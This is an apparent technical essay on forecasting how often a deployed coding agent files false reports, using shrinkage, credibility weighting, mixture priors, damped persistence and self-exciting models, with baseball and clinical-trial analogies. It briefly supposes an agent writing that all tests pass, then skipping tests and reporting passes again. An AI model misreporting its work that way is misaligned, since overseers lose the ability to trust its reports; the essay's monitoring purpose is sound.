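A new agent has no archive, so its first base rate has to come from a predecessor or similar agents. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a conservative way to combine an old system's failure record with the assessor's confidence in its replacement. As a simplified example, suppose the team is 80% sure that the new agent's failure rate is no higher than the old one's 2%, and thinks it could otherwise be as high as 10%. The highest expected rate consistent with those beliefs is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. More than half of that figure comes from the 20% doubt and the assumed 10%, judgements that the 10,000 archived tasks do little to support. It would help the team to check how often it was right the last few times it felt 80% sure.

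The range around a borrowed rate should be much wider than its sampling error. The old agent's rate lies between 1.7% and 2.3%, but if earlier replacements typically changed the rate by up to a factor of two in either direction, a fairer range for the new agent is 1% to 4%. Estimating that spread properly requires records from several versions. A rate borrowed from another company's agent needs an even wider range, because that company probably uses different graders and a different definition of a false report.

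### Do fast-changing systems have a base rate?

This history may still be usable after the model changes, because a behaviour rate is much cruder than a pattern of reasoning and can stay roughly the same even if the reasoning behind it looks quite different. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release and don't always announce changes to hosted models. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would have an operator suspend an agent whenever the provider releases a new version, discard the old baseline, and build a new one through testing before returning the agent to service. That makes sense for the monitor it describes, which compares the agent's chains of reasoning with a stored pattern, since a new model may reason in a recognisably different way.

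The prior odds in Bayes' rule should come from the history of earlier updates. Suppose the coding agent has had 12. The rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in nine of them, changed by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in two, and more than tripled in one. A jump like the latest one then has a base rate of 1 in 12, or prior odds of 1 to 11. Combined with the likelihood ratio of about 15 that allows for bunched failures, these odds make a real jump slightly more likely than not, whereas prior odds of 1 to 20 made it slightly less likely than not. With only 12 updates, the 95% Wilson interval for the base rate runs from 1.5% to 35%, so the team should try several priors and see whether its decision changes.

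Published comparisons between model versions can add to a short record. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. It measured the regression rate, which is the share of the old version's correct judgements that the new version got wrong. The rate was 2.3% for the minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, but 28% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. A different prompt cut the second figure to 11.5% but raised the rate in nearly all the other model families. A base rate of change therefore depends on the prompt as well as the models.

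Counting only regressions also overstates how much the total rate changes, because a new version fixes some cases while it breaks others. If an update removed 100 of the agent's 200 false reports and introduced 100 elsewhere, the rate would still be 2%. Predicting which cases will break is harder, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no indicator that works in all settings.

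The reference-class problem also applies to updates, since someone has to decide which past updates resemble the next one. Twelve small revisions are weak evidence about the first update that lets the agent change live servers. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their own forecasts are not evidence of robustness to sudden expansions in what a model can do. The evidence is better for routine updates, but it accumulates slowly because each update adds one observation, no matter how many tasks the team logs in between.

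## Weighting recent counts against the base rate

The coding agent's archive holds 10,000 tasks, but they come from only 13 earlier versions, the original and 12 updates. If the team pooled them with the 200 recent tasks, it would get 212 false reports in 10,200 tasks, or 2.1%, and the recent logs would barely affect the estimate. Pooling makes sense only if the new version has the same rate as the old ones. The team could more realistically assume that each version has its own fixed rate and that these rates are scattered around 2%. The archive is then evidence about the rates versions usually have, and only the recent logs are direct evidence about the new version's rate. Rates can also drift within a version, but the forecast is simpler if the team ignores that at first.

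### The beta-binomial update

To combine the two records, the team needs a probability distribution for the scatter of version rates. The usual choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which gives a rate θ between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}.$$

A Beta(a, b) distribution has a mean of a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(6, 294) has a mean of 6/300 = 2% and a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. Under this prior, about 95% of versions have rates between 0.7% and 3.9%.

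If a version's true rate is θ, the probability of x false reports in n independent tasks is proportional to $\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this probability. Both are powers of θ and 1 − θ, so the exponents add:

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1} \times \theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x} = \theta^{a+x-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-x-1}.$$

The result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The team only has to add the number of recent false reports to a and the number of recent clean tasks to b. The new mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n).

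Now write k for a + b, μ for the base rate a/k, and r for the recent rate x/n. Then a = kμ and x = nr, and the mean becomes

$$\frac{nr + k\mu}{n+k} = Z\,r + (1-Z)\,\mu, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n+k}.$$

The credibility weight Z is the share of the estimate that comes from the recent rate. The prior strength k is the number of tasks that the base rate counts as. When the recent sample reaches k tasks, the two rates get equal weight.

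With k = 300 and 200 recent tasks, Z is 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.6%. If failures cluster, so that the 200 tasks carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, Z falls to 0.25 and the estimate to 3.0%.

The formula doesn't include the size of the archive. Ten times as many tasks from the same 13 versions would give more precise estimates of those versions' rates, but wouldn't make the next version any more likely to resemble them.

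### An interval for the rate and one for next week

After the update, the distribution for the agent's rate is Beta(18, 482), and its central 95% runs from about 2.2% to 5.4%. In a week of 1,000 tasks, that would correspond to between 22 and 54 false reports. But the interval for next week's count has to be wider, because the count would vary by chance even if the team knew the rate exactly. The standard deviation of the rate is 0.83 percentage points, and chance in a sample of 1,000 adds another 0.59. Variances add, so the standard deviation for next week's share is

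$$\sqrt{0.83^2 + 0.59^2} \approx 1.02 \text{ points}.$$

The count follows a beta-binomial distribution with a mean of 36 and a 95% interval from about 18 to 58. In a week of 100,000 tasks, chance variation would nearly vanish relative to the count, but the uncertainty about the rate would be as large as before.

Next week's tasks will also come in clusters. If they count as half as many independent tasks, as the recent ones did, the forecast is 30 false reports, with an interval of roughly 10 to 55. The base rate implies 20, which is well inside that interval. A team that wants a narrower interval needs a larger set of recent logs or a better estimate of how much versions differ.

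### Where k comes from

Insurers have long faced this problem when they set a premium for a factory with a short accident record in an industry with a long one. In 1967 the actuary Hans Bühlmann derived the weight from two variances:

$$k = \frac{\text{average variance within a group}}{\text{variance between groups' true rates}}.$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance of a single task is θ(1 − θ), which averages about 0.0195 over the agent's versions. The variance between versions is 0.0081², or about 0.000065. Dividing the first by the second gives Bühlmann's ratio, 300, which is exactly a + b when the prior is beta. His estimate has the smallest expected squared error of any linear function of the recent rate, whether or not the distribution of true rates is beta, as long as it has those variances.

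The team can observe only the versions' measured rates, which vary more than the true rates because they include sampling error. Suppose the 13 measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. With about 770 tasks per version, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.50 points. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.95^2 - 0.50^2} \approx 0.81$ points for the true rates, so k is about 300.

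This estimate is much less certain than it looks. If version rates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for k runs from about 90 to 930, and the forecast falls from 4.8% to 2.7% across it. If the same spread came from only four versions, the interval would run from about 15 to over 5,000, which ranges from nearly ignoring the archive to nearly ignoring the recent logs.

Large studies have this difficulty too. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) estimated how much the prevalence of toxoplasmosis varied between 36 cities in El Salvador. The estimated between-city variance was 0.012, but values from 0.004 to 0.037 were plausible.

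Treating a poorly known spread as exact makes intervals too narrow. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) simulated a method that pools answers from two language models. When the method had to estimate the spread between the models, its 90% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with one answer per model and 68% with ten. When it was given the correct spread, coverage stayed at 90%.

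Some researchers fix k, the prior strength, by hand. *DIAG* (2026) sets k to a small constant when it uses the update formula to estimate which mathematics topics yield usable training examples. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives k its own probability distribution, which seems better when the forecast depends heavily on k.

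Suppose the team considers k = 100, k = 300 and k = 900 equally plausible. A count of 12 in 200 is about 2.4 times as probable under k = 100 as under k = 300, because k = 100 allows versions to differ more. Weighting the three forecasts by how probable the count is under each k gives 4.2% instead of 3.6%. A surprising recent count is therefore also evidence that versions differ more than the team assumed.

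### Tests on baseball

Shrinkage means moving a measured rate towards a group average. The best-known test of whether it improves forecasts uses baseball batting averages. A batting average is the share of a player's attempts ("at-bats") that produce a hit. Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used only those at-bats to predict each player's average over the rest of the season, which for most players included several hundred more at-bats.

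They had no outside estimate of k, so they worked out the spread of ability from the 18 averages, an approach called empirical Bayes. It gave each player's own record a weight of 0.21, which implies a k of about 170 at-bats.

On a scale that gives every average the same sampling variance, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the shrunken ones 5.01. The shrunken averages were closer for 15 of the 18 players. In ordinary batting averages, the typical error fell from about 0.065 to 0.035. Thurman Munson, for example, hit 0.178 in his first 45 at-bats and went on to hit 0.316. Shrinkage raised his forecast to 0.244, which cut the error about in half, though it was still the largest of the 18.

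However, most of that gain came from giving the recent record less weight. Predicting the group's early average of 0.265 for everyone would have given a typical error of about 0.037, nearly as low as the error from shrinkage.

*In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) found a similar result in a larger test, using the first three months of the 2005 season to predict batting averages for the rest. It based its estimates on 567 players and checked the predictions for the 499 who had at least 11 at-bats in each half. After removing chance variation in the second half, predicting the overall average for every player gave 85% of the squared error of using each player's own first-half average, and the best shrinkage method gave 51%.

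The choice of group mattered at least as much. Pitchers bat far worse than other players, averaging 0.153 against 0.255 in the first half. Once Brown separated the two groups, each group's average predicted its players' batting about as well as any shrinkage method. A team should also check whether all versions belong in one group before it shrinks one version's rate towards their average.

Brown also calculated how long a player's record has to be before the raw average predicts as well as the group average. For all players together, it was about 3.6 months. Players within each group are more alike, so the record has to be longer, at a season and a half for non-pitchers and 3.4 seasons for pitchers, who bat far less often. For the coding agent, the break-even point is k, which is 300 tasks. With 200 tasks, the typical error in estimating a version's rate is 0.99 points for the recent rate,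 0.81 for the base rate and 0.63 for the combination. These are averages over all versions, assuming that k is right and the tasks are independent.

Two of Brown's shrinkage methods predicted worse than the overall average did, at least partly because better batters get more at-bats. Those methods gave most weight to the regular players, whose averages lay close together, so they underestimated the spread and shrank too much. Estimates of k from an agent's software versions probably have the same problem, since a team rolls back a bad version after a few hundred tasks and leaves a good one running for months. Giving each version equal weight when estimating the spread reduces this bias, but the short-lived versions then add more noise.

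### When shrinkage harms an unusual version

In 1961 James and Stein proved that shrinkage has a lower total expected squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. The theorem requires normally distributed errors and at least three quantities, or four if they are shrunk towards their own average. It guarantees a lower error only for the total. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026), which uses past experiments to improve the estimate from a single new one, points out that the guarantee does not apply in that case. It also doesn't apply to a team forecasting one behaviour of one version, which has to rely on its prior being about right.

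Shrinkage can make the estimate for an individual much worse. Efron and Morris calculated that, with 18 players, the expected squared error for one of them could be up to 4.6 times that of his raw average. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, as a hard case. He hit 0.400 in his first 45 at-bats and 0.346 afterwards. Shrinkage predicted 0.290, which was off by slightly more than his raw average was.

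A simulation can distinguish bad luck from a systematic fault, which a single season can't. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* simulated 1,000 early seasons of 90 at-bats for a partly artificial version of these players. The shrunken estimate for Clemente was too low every time. Shrinkage did worse than the raw average for the two best and two worst players, and better for the other 14.

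The coding agent's update may be a case like Clemente's. If its true rate is 6%, the formula will give an average of 3.6% over repeated 200-task samples. With k = 300 and n = 200, shrinkage has a larger expected error than the recent rate for versions whose true rate is above about 4.2% or below about 0.95%. Only about 8% of versions fall in those ranges under the prior, but the team most needs to catch the ones above 4.2%.

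Shrinkage can also make intervals for individual groups less reliable. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials with 25 subgroups of patients, and shrinkage reduced the overall error in every scenario. But in some settings, the 95% intervals it produced for a subgroup contained the true effect as little as 73% of the time.

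Efron and Morris suggested limiting how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. Their limit cut the worst-case figure from 4.6 to 1.5 while keeping 80% of the expected benefit. It improved the estimate for Clemente but increased the total error on the 1970 data. Outside knowledge is better protection where the team has it. Baseball followers knew that Clemente was an unusually good hitter, and an engineer may know that this update replaced the whole model when earlier ones only changed a few instructions.

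### Hierarchical models in AI evaluations

A hierarchical model jointly estimates each group's rate, the average across groups and the spread between them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies such models to AI evaluations and provides software intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. The model uses a normal distribution on the log-odds scale instead of a beta distribution, but it pulls each group's estimate toward the average in much the same way.

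The first example covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's accuracy estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw shares of correct answers because Z is nearly 1 with so many questions. The estimate of overall accuracy changed much more. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two subjects. Two subjects provide little evidence of how much subjects differ in general, so the overall estimate depends considerably on the prior assumed for that spread.

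The agent's base rate also depends on whether tasks or versions are weighted equally. The 2% figure weights every task equally, so it mostly reflects the versions that stayed in service longest. The average of the 13 version rates is more relevant to a forecast about a new version, and it could well be higher than 2% if the bad versions were in service only briefly.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. Stability is useful but is weak evidence of accuracy, because an estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable.

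Predictive checks are more convincing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks, fitted one model that treated its five tasks separately and another that partially pooled them. The researchers chose the second because it better predicted results left out of the fit. The baseball tests are still closer to the team's problem because they compare each forecast with what happened later.

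*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses frequentist methods, which don't require priors, though it concedes that one of the intervals it recommends supports the Bayesian case. The choice makes little difference for a large evaluation of one fixed model. But with 200 tasks from a new version and a long history of similar ones, discarding the history would lose a lot of useful evidence.

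### When the history and the recent logs disagree

The prior may be wrong for the new version. Under Beta(6, 294), the chance of a true rate above 6% is about one in 4,000, and the chance of 12 or more false reports in 200 tasks is about 1%. The recent count is therefore surprising even after allowing for ordinary differences between versions.

Medical statisticians have studied this kind of conflict because they sometimes supplement a small trial with patients from an earlier one. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* attributes the power prior to Ibrahim and Chen. This method raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For counts, that means multiplying the old counts by the power, so at a power of 0.03 the archive's 200 false reports in 10,000 tasks count as 6 in 300. If the team starts with no other prior information, this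 is the same as using a Beta(6, 294) prior.

| Power | Tasks the archive counts for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 0.03 | 300 | 3.6% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 6.0% |

*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which combined two trials in this way, gives two reasons for using a power below 1. A very large old data set would otherwise outweigh a small new one, and the two samples may differ in ways that matter. Both reasons apply to the agent. But a fixed power, like a fixed k, gives the history the same weight whether the recent rate is 2.5% or 10%.

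A robust mixture prior gives the history less weight when the recent count disagrees with it. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* attributes this prior to Schmidli and colleagues and describes it as an average of a prior based on history and a flat one, Beta(1, 1), under which all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. The weight on the flat part is the prior probability that the new case doesn't follow the old pattern, which the team might set at 10%. After seeing the count, the team updates each part separately, then updates the weights according to how well each part predicted the count.

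The historical prior gave exactly 12 false reports in 200 tasks a probability of 0.46%. The flat prior makes all 201 possible counts equally likely, so it gave 12 a probability of 1/201, or 0.50%. The new weight on the historical part is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0046}{0.9 \times 0.0046 + 0.1 \times 0.0050} \approx 0.89.$$

The historical part estimates 3.6%. The flat part becomes Beta(13, 189), with a mean of 6.4%. The combined estimate is 0.89 × 3.6% + 0.11 × 6.4% ≈ 3.9%. The weights barely moved because the two parts predicted the count about equally well. With a more extreme count, they move quickly:

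| False reports in 200 tasks | Historical prior only | Weight left on history | 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (3%) | 2.4% | 99% | 2.4% |
| 12 (6%) | 3.6% | 89% | 3.9% |
| 16 (8%) | 4.4% | 38% | 6.9% |
| 20 (10%) | 5.2% | 3% | 10.2% |

A flat prior puts 90% of its probability on rates above 10%, which nobody expects from this agent. It gives a count of 12 little probability, so the historical part keeps too much weight. If the team replaced it with Beta(1, 19), which is still broad but has a mean of 5%, the historical part's weight would fall to 58% and the estimate would rise to 4.6%. A vague component that covers only credible failure rates seems better here.

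The 10% is also a judgement. According to *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*, the weight should in principle reflect the analyst's beliefs, but researchers often choose it to limit false positives. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* describes a trial that put half the weight on a vague component because the earlier patients might differ considerably from the new ones. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* bases the weight on a test of whether old and new results differ by more than a preset margin.

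For the coding agent, one of the 12 earlier updates more than tripled the rate, so 10% is reasonable, though the record is consistent with anything from 1.5% to 35%. With the flat component, varying the figure across that range changes the estimate only from 3.6% to 4.6%. The team should exclude the update that more than tripled the rate when it estimates the spread for the historical part, to avoid counting the same jump twice.

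No choice of weight removes the risk of borrowing from history that doesn't apply. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites earlier work showing that a trial designed to control false positives even when historical and current data conflict may gain no power from its historical patients, and can even lose some. A software team can sometimes avoid this problem by grading another few hundred recent tasks, but a trial of a rare disease can seldom collect more data.

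If it can't, the mixture affects the range of possible rates more than the central estimate. The probability that the agent's true rate is above 6% is about 0.6% under the historical prior alone, and about 7% under the 90/10 mixture with the flat prior. A 7% chance may be enough to justify rolling back the update, even though the forecast has risen by only 0.3 percentage points.

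## Forecasting a rate that drifts

The 3.6% estimate is of the coding agent's current rate. To forecast next month's rate, the team also has to estimate how much of the current gap from the base rate will remain by then, and a bigger sample of recent tasks doesn't help with that. If the recent 6% came from 20,000 tasks instead of 200, the team would know the current rate almost exactly. But that rate would be a poor forecast for next month if the cause was a faulty test server that engineers will replace on Thursday.

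### The damped forecast

A simple forecast keeps a fixed share of the departure each week:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{base rate} + \phi^{h} \times (\text{current estimate} - \text{base rate}),$$

where $h$ is the number of weeks ahead and φ is the average share of a departure that survives from one week to the next. If φ is 1, the forecast stays at the current estimate. If φ is 0, it goes straight back to the base rate. With φ = 0.7, the agent's departure of 1.6 points shrinks to 1.1 points after one week and 0.4 after four, so the forecast is 3.1% one week ahead and 2.4% four weeks ahead. To plan reviewers for the whole month, the team should average the four weekly forecasts, which gives 2.7%.

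Shrinking the estimate from 6% to 3.6% removed the part of the departure from 2% that was probably chance, and damping it further to 3.1% removes a part that is probably real but won't last. A team that skipped the shrinking would forecast 2% + 0.7 × 4 points = 4.8% for next week.

Climate forecasters call this method damped persistence. climpred's *Reference Forecasts*, a manual page for climate-forecasting software, lists it with plain persistence and the long-run average as simple baselines for judging other forecasts. Barnston (2010) describes seasonal forecasts that used it for sea temperatures outside the tropics, with departures from the average shrinking to about 37% of their size in three months, which is equivalent to a φ of 0.72 a month.

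The damped forecast is a weighted average of the persistence and base-rate forecasts, with a weight of $\phi^h$ on persistence. Murphy (1992) considers such a combination in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*. To show why the damped forecast is attractive, the table gives typical errors as multiples of the base-rate forecast's error, assuming that φ is 0.7 and that the team knows the current rate exactly.

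| Weeks ahead | Base rate | Persistence | Damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

Persistence is more accurate than the base rate only while more than half of the departure remains, which here is just under two weeks. Niraula (2021) describes the same pattern for sea ice, with persistence better at short range and the long-run average better at long range. Eventually today's departure is unrelated to the future one, and the persistence forecast is wrong by the difference between the two. Its error then has twice the variance of the base rate's error, so the typical error is √2 times as large. ECMWF, the European weather centre, gives the same limit for weather forecasts, 41% above the error of the long-run average.

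All this assumes that the rate returns to 2%, but a new version may have its own long-run rate. *To center or not to center?* models each person's daily mood as returning to that person's own equilibrium. If half of the agent's 1.6-point departure is permanent, the forecast four weeks ahead is 2% + 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.8 ≈ 3.0%, instead of 2.4%. A φ estimated from ordinary fluctuations under the old versions doesn't measure how long an update's effects last.

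### Estimating φ from weekly rates

The usual model behind the damped forecast is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), in which this week's departure from the average is φ times last week's plus a new random shock. To estimate φ, the team can subtract the average from one version's weekly rates, plot each week's departure against the previous week's, and take the slope of the best-fitting line.

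Sampling noise makes this slope too small. An unlucky sample looks like a departure, but bad luck in one week's sample doesn't carry over to the next. In a long series, the slope comes out at

$$\phi \times \frac{\text{variance of true weekly rates}}{\text{variance of true weekly rates} + \text{sampling variance}}.$$

If the true weekly rates have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points and the team grades 200 tasks a week, the sampling error is about 1 point, and a true φ of 0.7 produces a slope of only 0.28. With 1,000 tasks a week, the slope would be 0.54.

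To forecast next week's rate, the team can still multiply the raw departure of 4 points by the slope of 0.28. This gives a forecast of 3.1%, the same as shrinking first and damping afterwards, because the slope already includes the shrinkage. Applying the slope to the 3.6% estimate is a mistake because it corrects for noise twice. It is also a mistake to raise the slope to the fourth power for a forecast four weeks ahead, which gives a multiplier of 0.006, while the fourth power of 0.7 is 0.24.

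One remedy is to divide the slope by the fraction in the formula. Another is to divide the covariance of departures two weeks apart by the covariance of departures one week apart. Independent sampling noise affects neither covariance on average, so the ratio estimates φ, though the estimate is rather unstable in a short series. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, used simulated data to compare two models that allow for measurement error. An AR(1) model with a separate noise term did better overall, and they recommend fitting it with Bayesian methods when the series is short.

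A short series also biases the estimate of φ downward, because the team estimates the average from the same weeks. The bias is roughly −(1 + 3φ)/T for T weeks, or about −0.12 for 26 weeks and a φ of 0.7. Even with perfect measurements, the standard error would be about 0.14. Low rates also make the data lopsided. *Skewness and Staging* examines the concern that models of this type assume normally distributed data, whereas healthy people's symptom scores cluster near zero. The data for an agent with about four false reports a week are just as lopsided, so a model for counts is safer.

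### Discounting old counts

Many teams would rather not estimate φ, and exponential discounting is an easier way to keep an estimate up to date. Each week, the team multiplies its stored counts by a discount factor δ, then adds the new ones. With δ = 0.8, a task from last week counts 80% as much as one from this week, and a task from four weeks ago counts 41% as much. The weekly weights add up to 1/(1 − δ) = 5, so the effective window is five weeks. With a fixed five-week window, the estimate can jump when a bad week drops out, but discounting reduces that week's weight gradually.

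Say the team grades 200 tasks a week and finds 12, then 7, then 5 false reports. The discounted total is 12 × 0.64 + 7 × 0.8 + 5 ≈ 18.3 false reports in 488 tasks, or 3.7%. Without discounting, the total would be 24 in 600, or 4.0%. The tasks in a long discounted record are on average δ/(1 − δ) = 4 weeks old, so if the true rate rose by 0.1 percentage points every week, the estimate would always be about 0.4 percentage points too low.

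The team has to decide whether to add the base rate before or after discounting the logs. Its prior is equivalent to 6 false reports in 300 tasks. Adding these counts after discounting gives 24.3 in 788, or 3.1%, and the base rate permanently influences the estimate. If the team adds them at the start and discounts them too, their influence fades, and a year later the estimate depends on recent logs alone. Discounting the prior is reasonable if the agent's rate can settle anywhere, but it discards useful information if the rate tends to return to about 2%.

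### The local-level model

Discounting leaves the team to pick δ. The local-level model derives it from how much the true rate moves in a week and how noisy the weekly measurement is. In this model the true rate takes a random step each week, with variance $Q$, and the team measures it with sampling variance $R$. If $P$ is the variance of the error in last week's estimate, the weekly update is

$$P^{-} = P + Q, \qquad G = \frac{P^{-}}{P^{-} + R},$$

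$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + G \times (\text{measured rate} - \text{old estimate}), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-G)\,P^{-}.$$

The first step adds uncertainty because the rate may have moved since last week. The Kalman gain $G$ is the fraction of the gap between the new measurement and the forecast that the team adds to the forecast, so it is the same kind of quantity as the credibility weight Z. In the agent's first week after the update, $P^{-}$ is the variance between versions, 0.81² ≈ 0.66 in squared percentage points, and $R$ is about 0.98 for 200 tasks. The gain is therefore 0.66/(0.66 + 0.98) ≈ 0.4, the same weight that produced the 3.6% estimate.

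If the true rate typically moves by 0.22 points a week, the gain is 0.31 in the second week and 0.27 in the third. A second week with 5 false reports in 200 tasks (2.5%) would lower the estimate by 0.31 × 1.1 points, to about 3.3%. After some months the gain settles at a level that depends only on the ratio $q = Q/R$:

$$G = \frac{\sqrt{q^2 + 4q} - q}{2}.$$

From then on, the update is the same as exponential discounting with δ = 1 − G.

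| Tasks graded a week | Sampling error (points) | Drift variance / sampling variance | Settled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 2.5 | 0.76 |

Even if the agent's behaviour drifts equally in both cases, a team that grades 10,000 tasks a week should rely mostly on the latest week's results, while a team that grades 200 should change its estimate slowly. If failures come in bunches, so that the 200 tasks carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the settled gain (the long-run weight on each new week's results) falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

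$Q$ is harder to estimate. The variance of the week-to-week change in the measured rate is $Q + 2R$. With 200 tasks a week, that is about 0.05 + 1.96, so drift would account for only about 2% of the variance. A grader that slowly becomes stricter would also look like drift, and the estimate would follow the grader. Larger weekly samples help with the noise, and an anchor set helps with changes in the grader.

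### Wandering or returning

In the local-level model, the rate has no tendency to return to a base rate, so the forecast is 3.6% for both next week and next year, and only the uncertainty grows. The standard deviation is 0.83 points today, 0.94 after four weeks and about 1.8 after a year, when the range within two standard deviations of the forecast extends down to zero. Over longer periods the range would include negative rates, so statisticians often model the log-odds as a random walk instead of the rate. In the AR(1) model with φ = 0.7, the forecast is back at 2.0% after 13 weeks, and the standard deviation levels off at the usual spread around the base rate.

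The choice matters only moderately for next week, moving the forecast between 3.6% and 3.1%, but it largely determines the forecast for next quarter. Half a year of weekly rates usually isn't enough to distinguish a φ of 0.9 from a φ of 1, yet 13 weeks ahead the first gives a forecast of 2.4% and the second 3.6%. Averaging the two forecasts is a sensible compromise until the team can compare the models' past errors at that horizon.

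Knowing the causes can also help. A rate is more likely to wander if its causes accumulate, for instance as customers' projects grow larger or users learn to give the agent harder work. It is more likely to return to its usual level if the cause is a temporary outage, or if engineers step in whenever false reports become common. If engineers have been stepping in, the φ estimated from past logs partly reflects their diligence and would be too low for a behaviour that nobody plans to fix.

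### Bursts

One false report may also cause others. If the agent writes in a project's notes that all tests pass, it may read the note in its next session, skip the tests and report a pass again. In a self-exciting process, each event raises the chance of further events. The standard model, which *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (2025) traces to Alan Hawkes in 1971, makes the expected number of events per day

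$$r(t) = b + \sum_{t_i < t} g(t - t_i),$$

where $b$ is a constant background rate and $g$ is the temporary addition from each earlier event, at time $t_i$.

The branching ratio is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) shows that it is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. Below 1, every cascade eventually dies out, and above 1 a cascade may grow without limit. At 0.5, ten spontaneous false reports a week lead to ten more, for a total of 20. If cascades are much shorter than a week, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about 9, twice what it would be for independent reports with the same average. According to *Bursting transition in a linear self-exciting point process* (2014), strong self-excitation can produce bursts without any outside cause. Engineers investigating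 a day with many false reports may therefore find no outside cause.

The high rate during a burst is real, and grading more of that day's tasks would confirm it, but it doesn't last. Suppose the delay between a trigger and the report it triggers is exponentially distributed with a mean of one day. With a branching ratio of 0.5, the excess rate halves about every 1.4 days, and only 3% of it remains after a week. The damped forecast's φ is then 0.03 a week, so the forecast for next week is almost equal to the base rate. If the branching ratio were 0.9, half of the excess would remain after a week.

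Data on human activity fit this picture fairly well. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) examined when people took part in crisis response. Among the records it classed as bursty, 79.7% of individuals and 69.3% of groups met its test for self-excitation, and cascades were short compared with the gaps between them. Software agents may behave differently. A team with 12 false reports has far too few events to fit a self-exciting model, and a test server that is down for an afternoon can produce clusters that look much like self-excitation. For a monthly forecast, the team can instead count clusters and multiply the number it expects that month by their average size.

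### How stable deployed models are

There is little published evidence about φ for AI systems. Estimating it requires regular measurements, and an outsider who didn't query a service last month usually can't go back and do so. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) has called for daily or weekly probing of language models on political topics.

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), covers only two points in time. It tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell if each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% because the June version called almost every number composite, and half were composite. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions. According to Kaplan, only 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers disagreed when the study put questions to the same version twice.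 These results show how much an update can change a rate, but not whether the rate drifts between updates.

When the model version is fixed, slow drift may be small. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score, 0.63 out of 1, showed no significant trend over 6,930 answers, and weekly averages barely moved. Scores varied more within each week, with daily and weekly rhythms accounting for about 20% of the variance and moving the score by up to 0.14. The researchers suspect that providers economise when their servers are busy, but they could not observe this. The study covered only one problem and one model, but a team can easily guard against such rhythms by sampling logs from whole weeks. If all 200 recent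 tasks came from Monday mornings, part of the agent's departure from the base rate could disappear by the afternoon.

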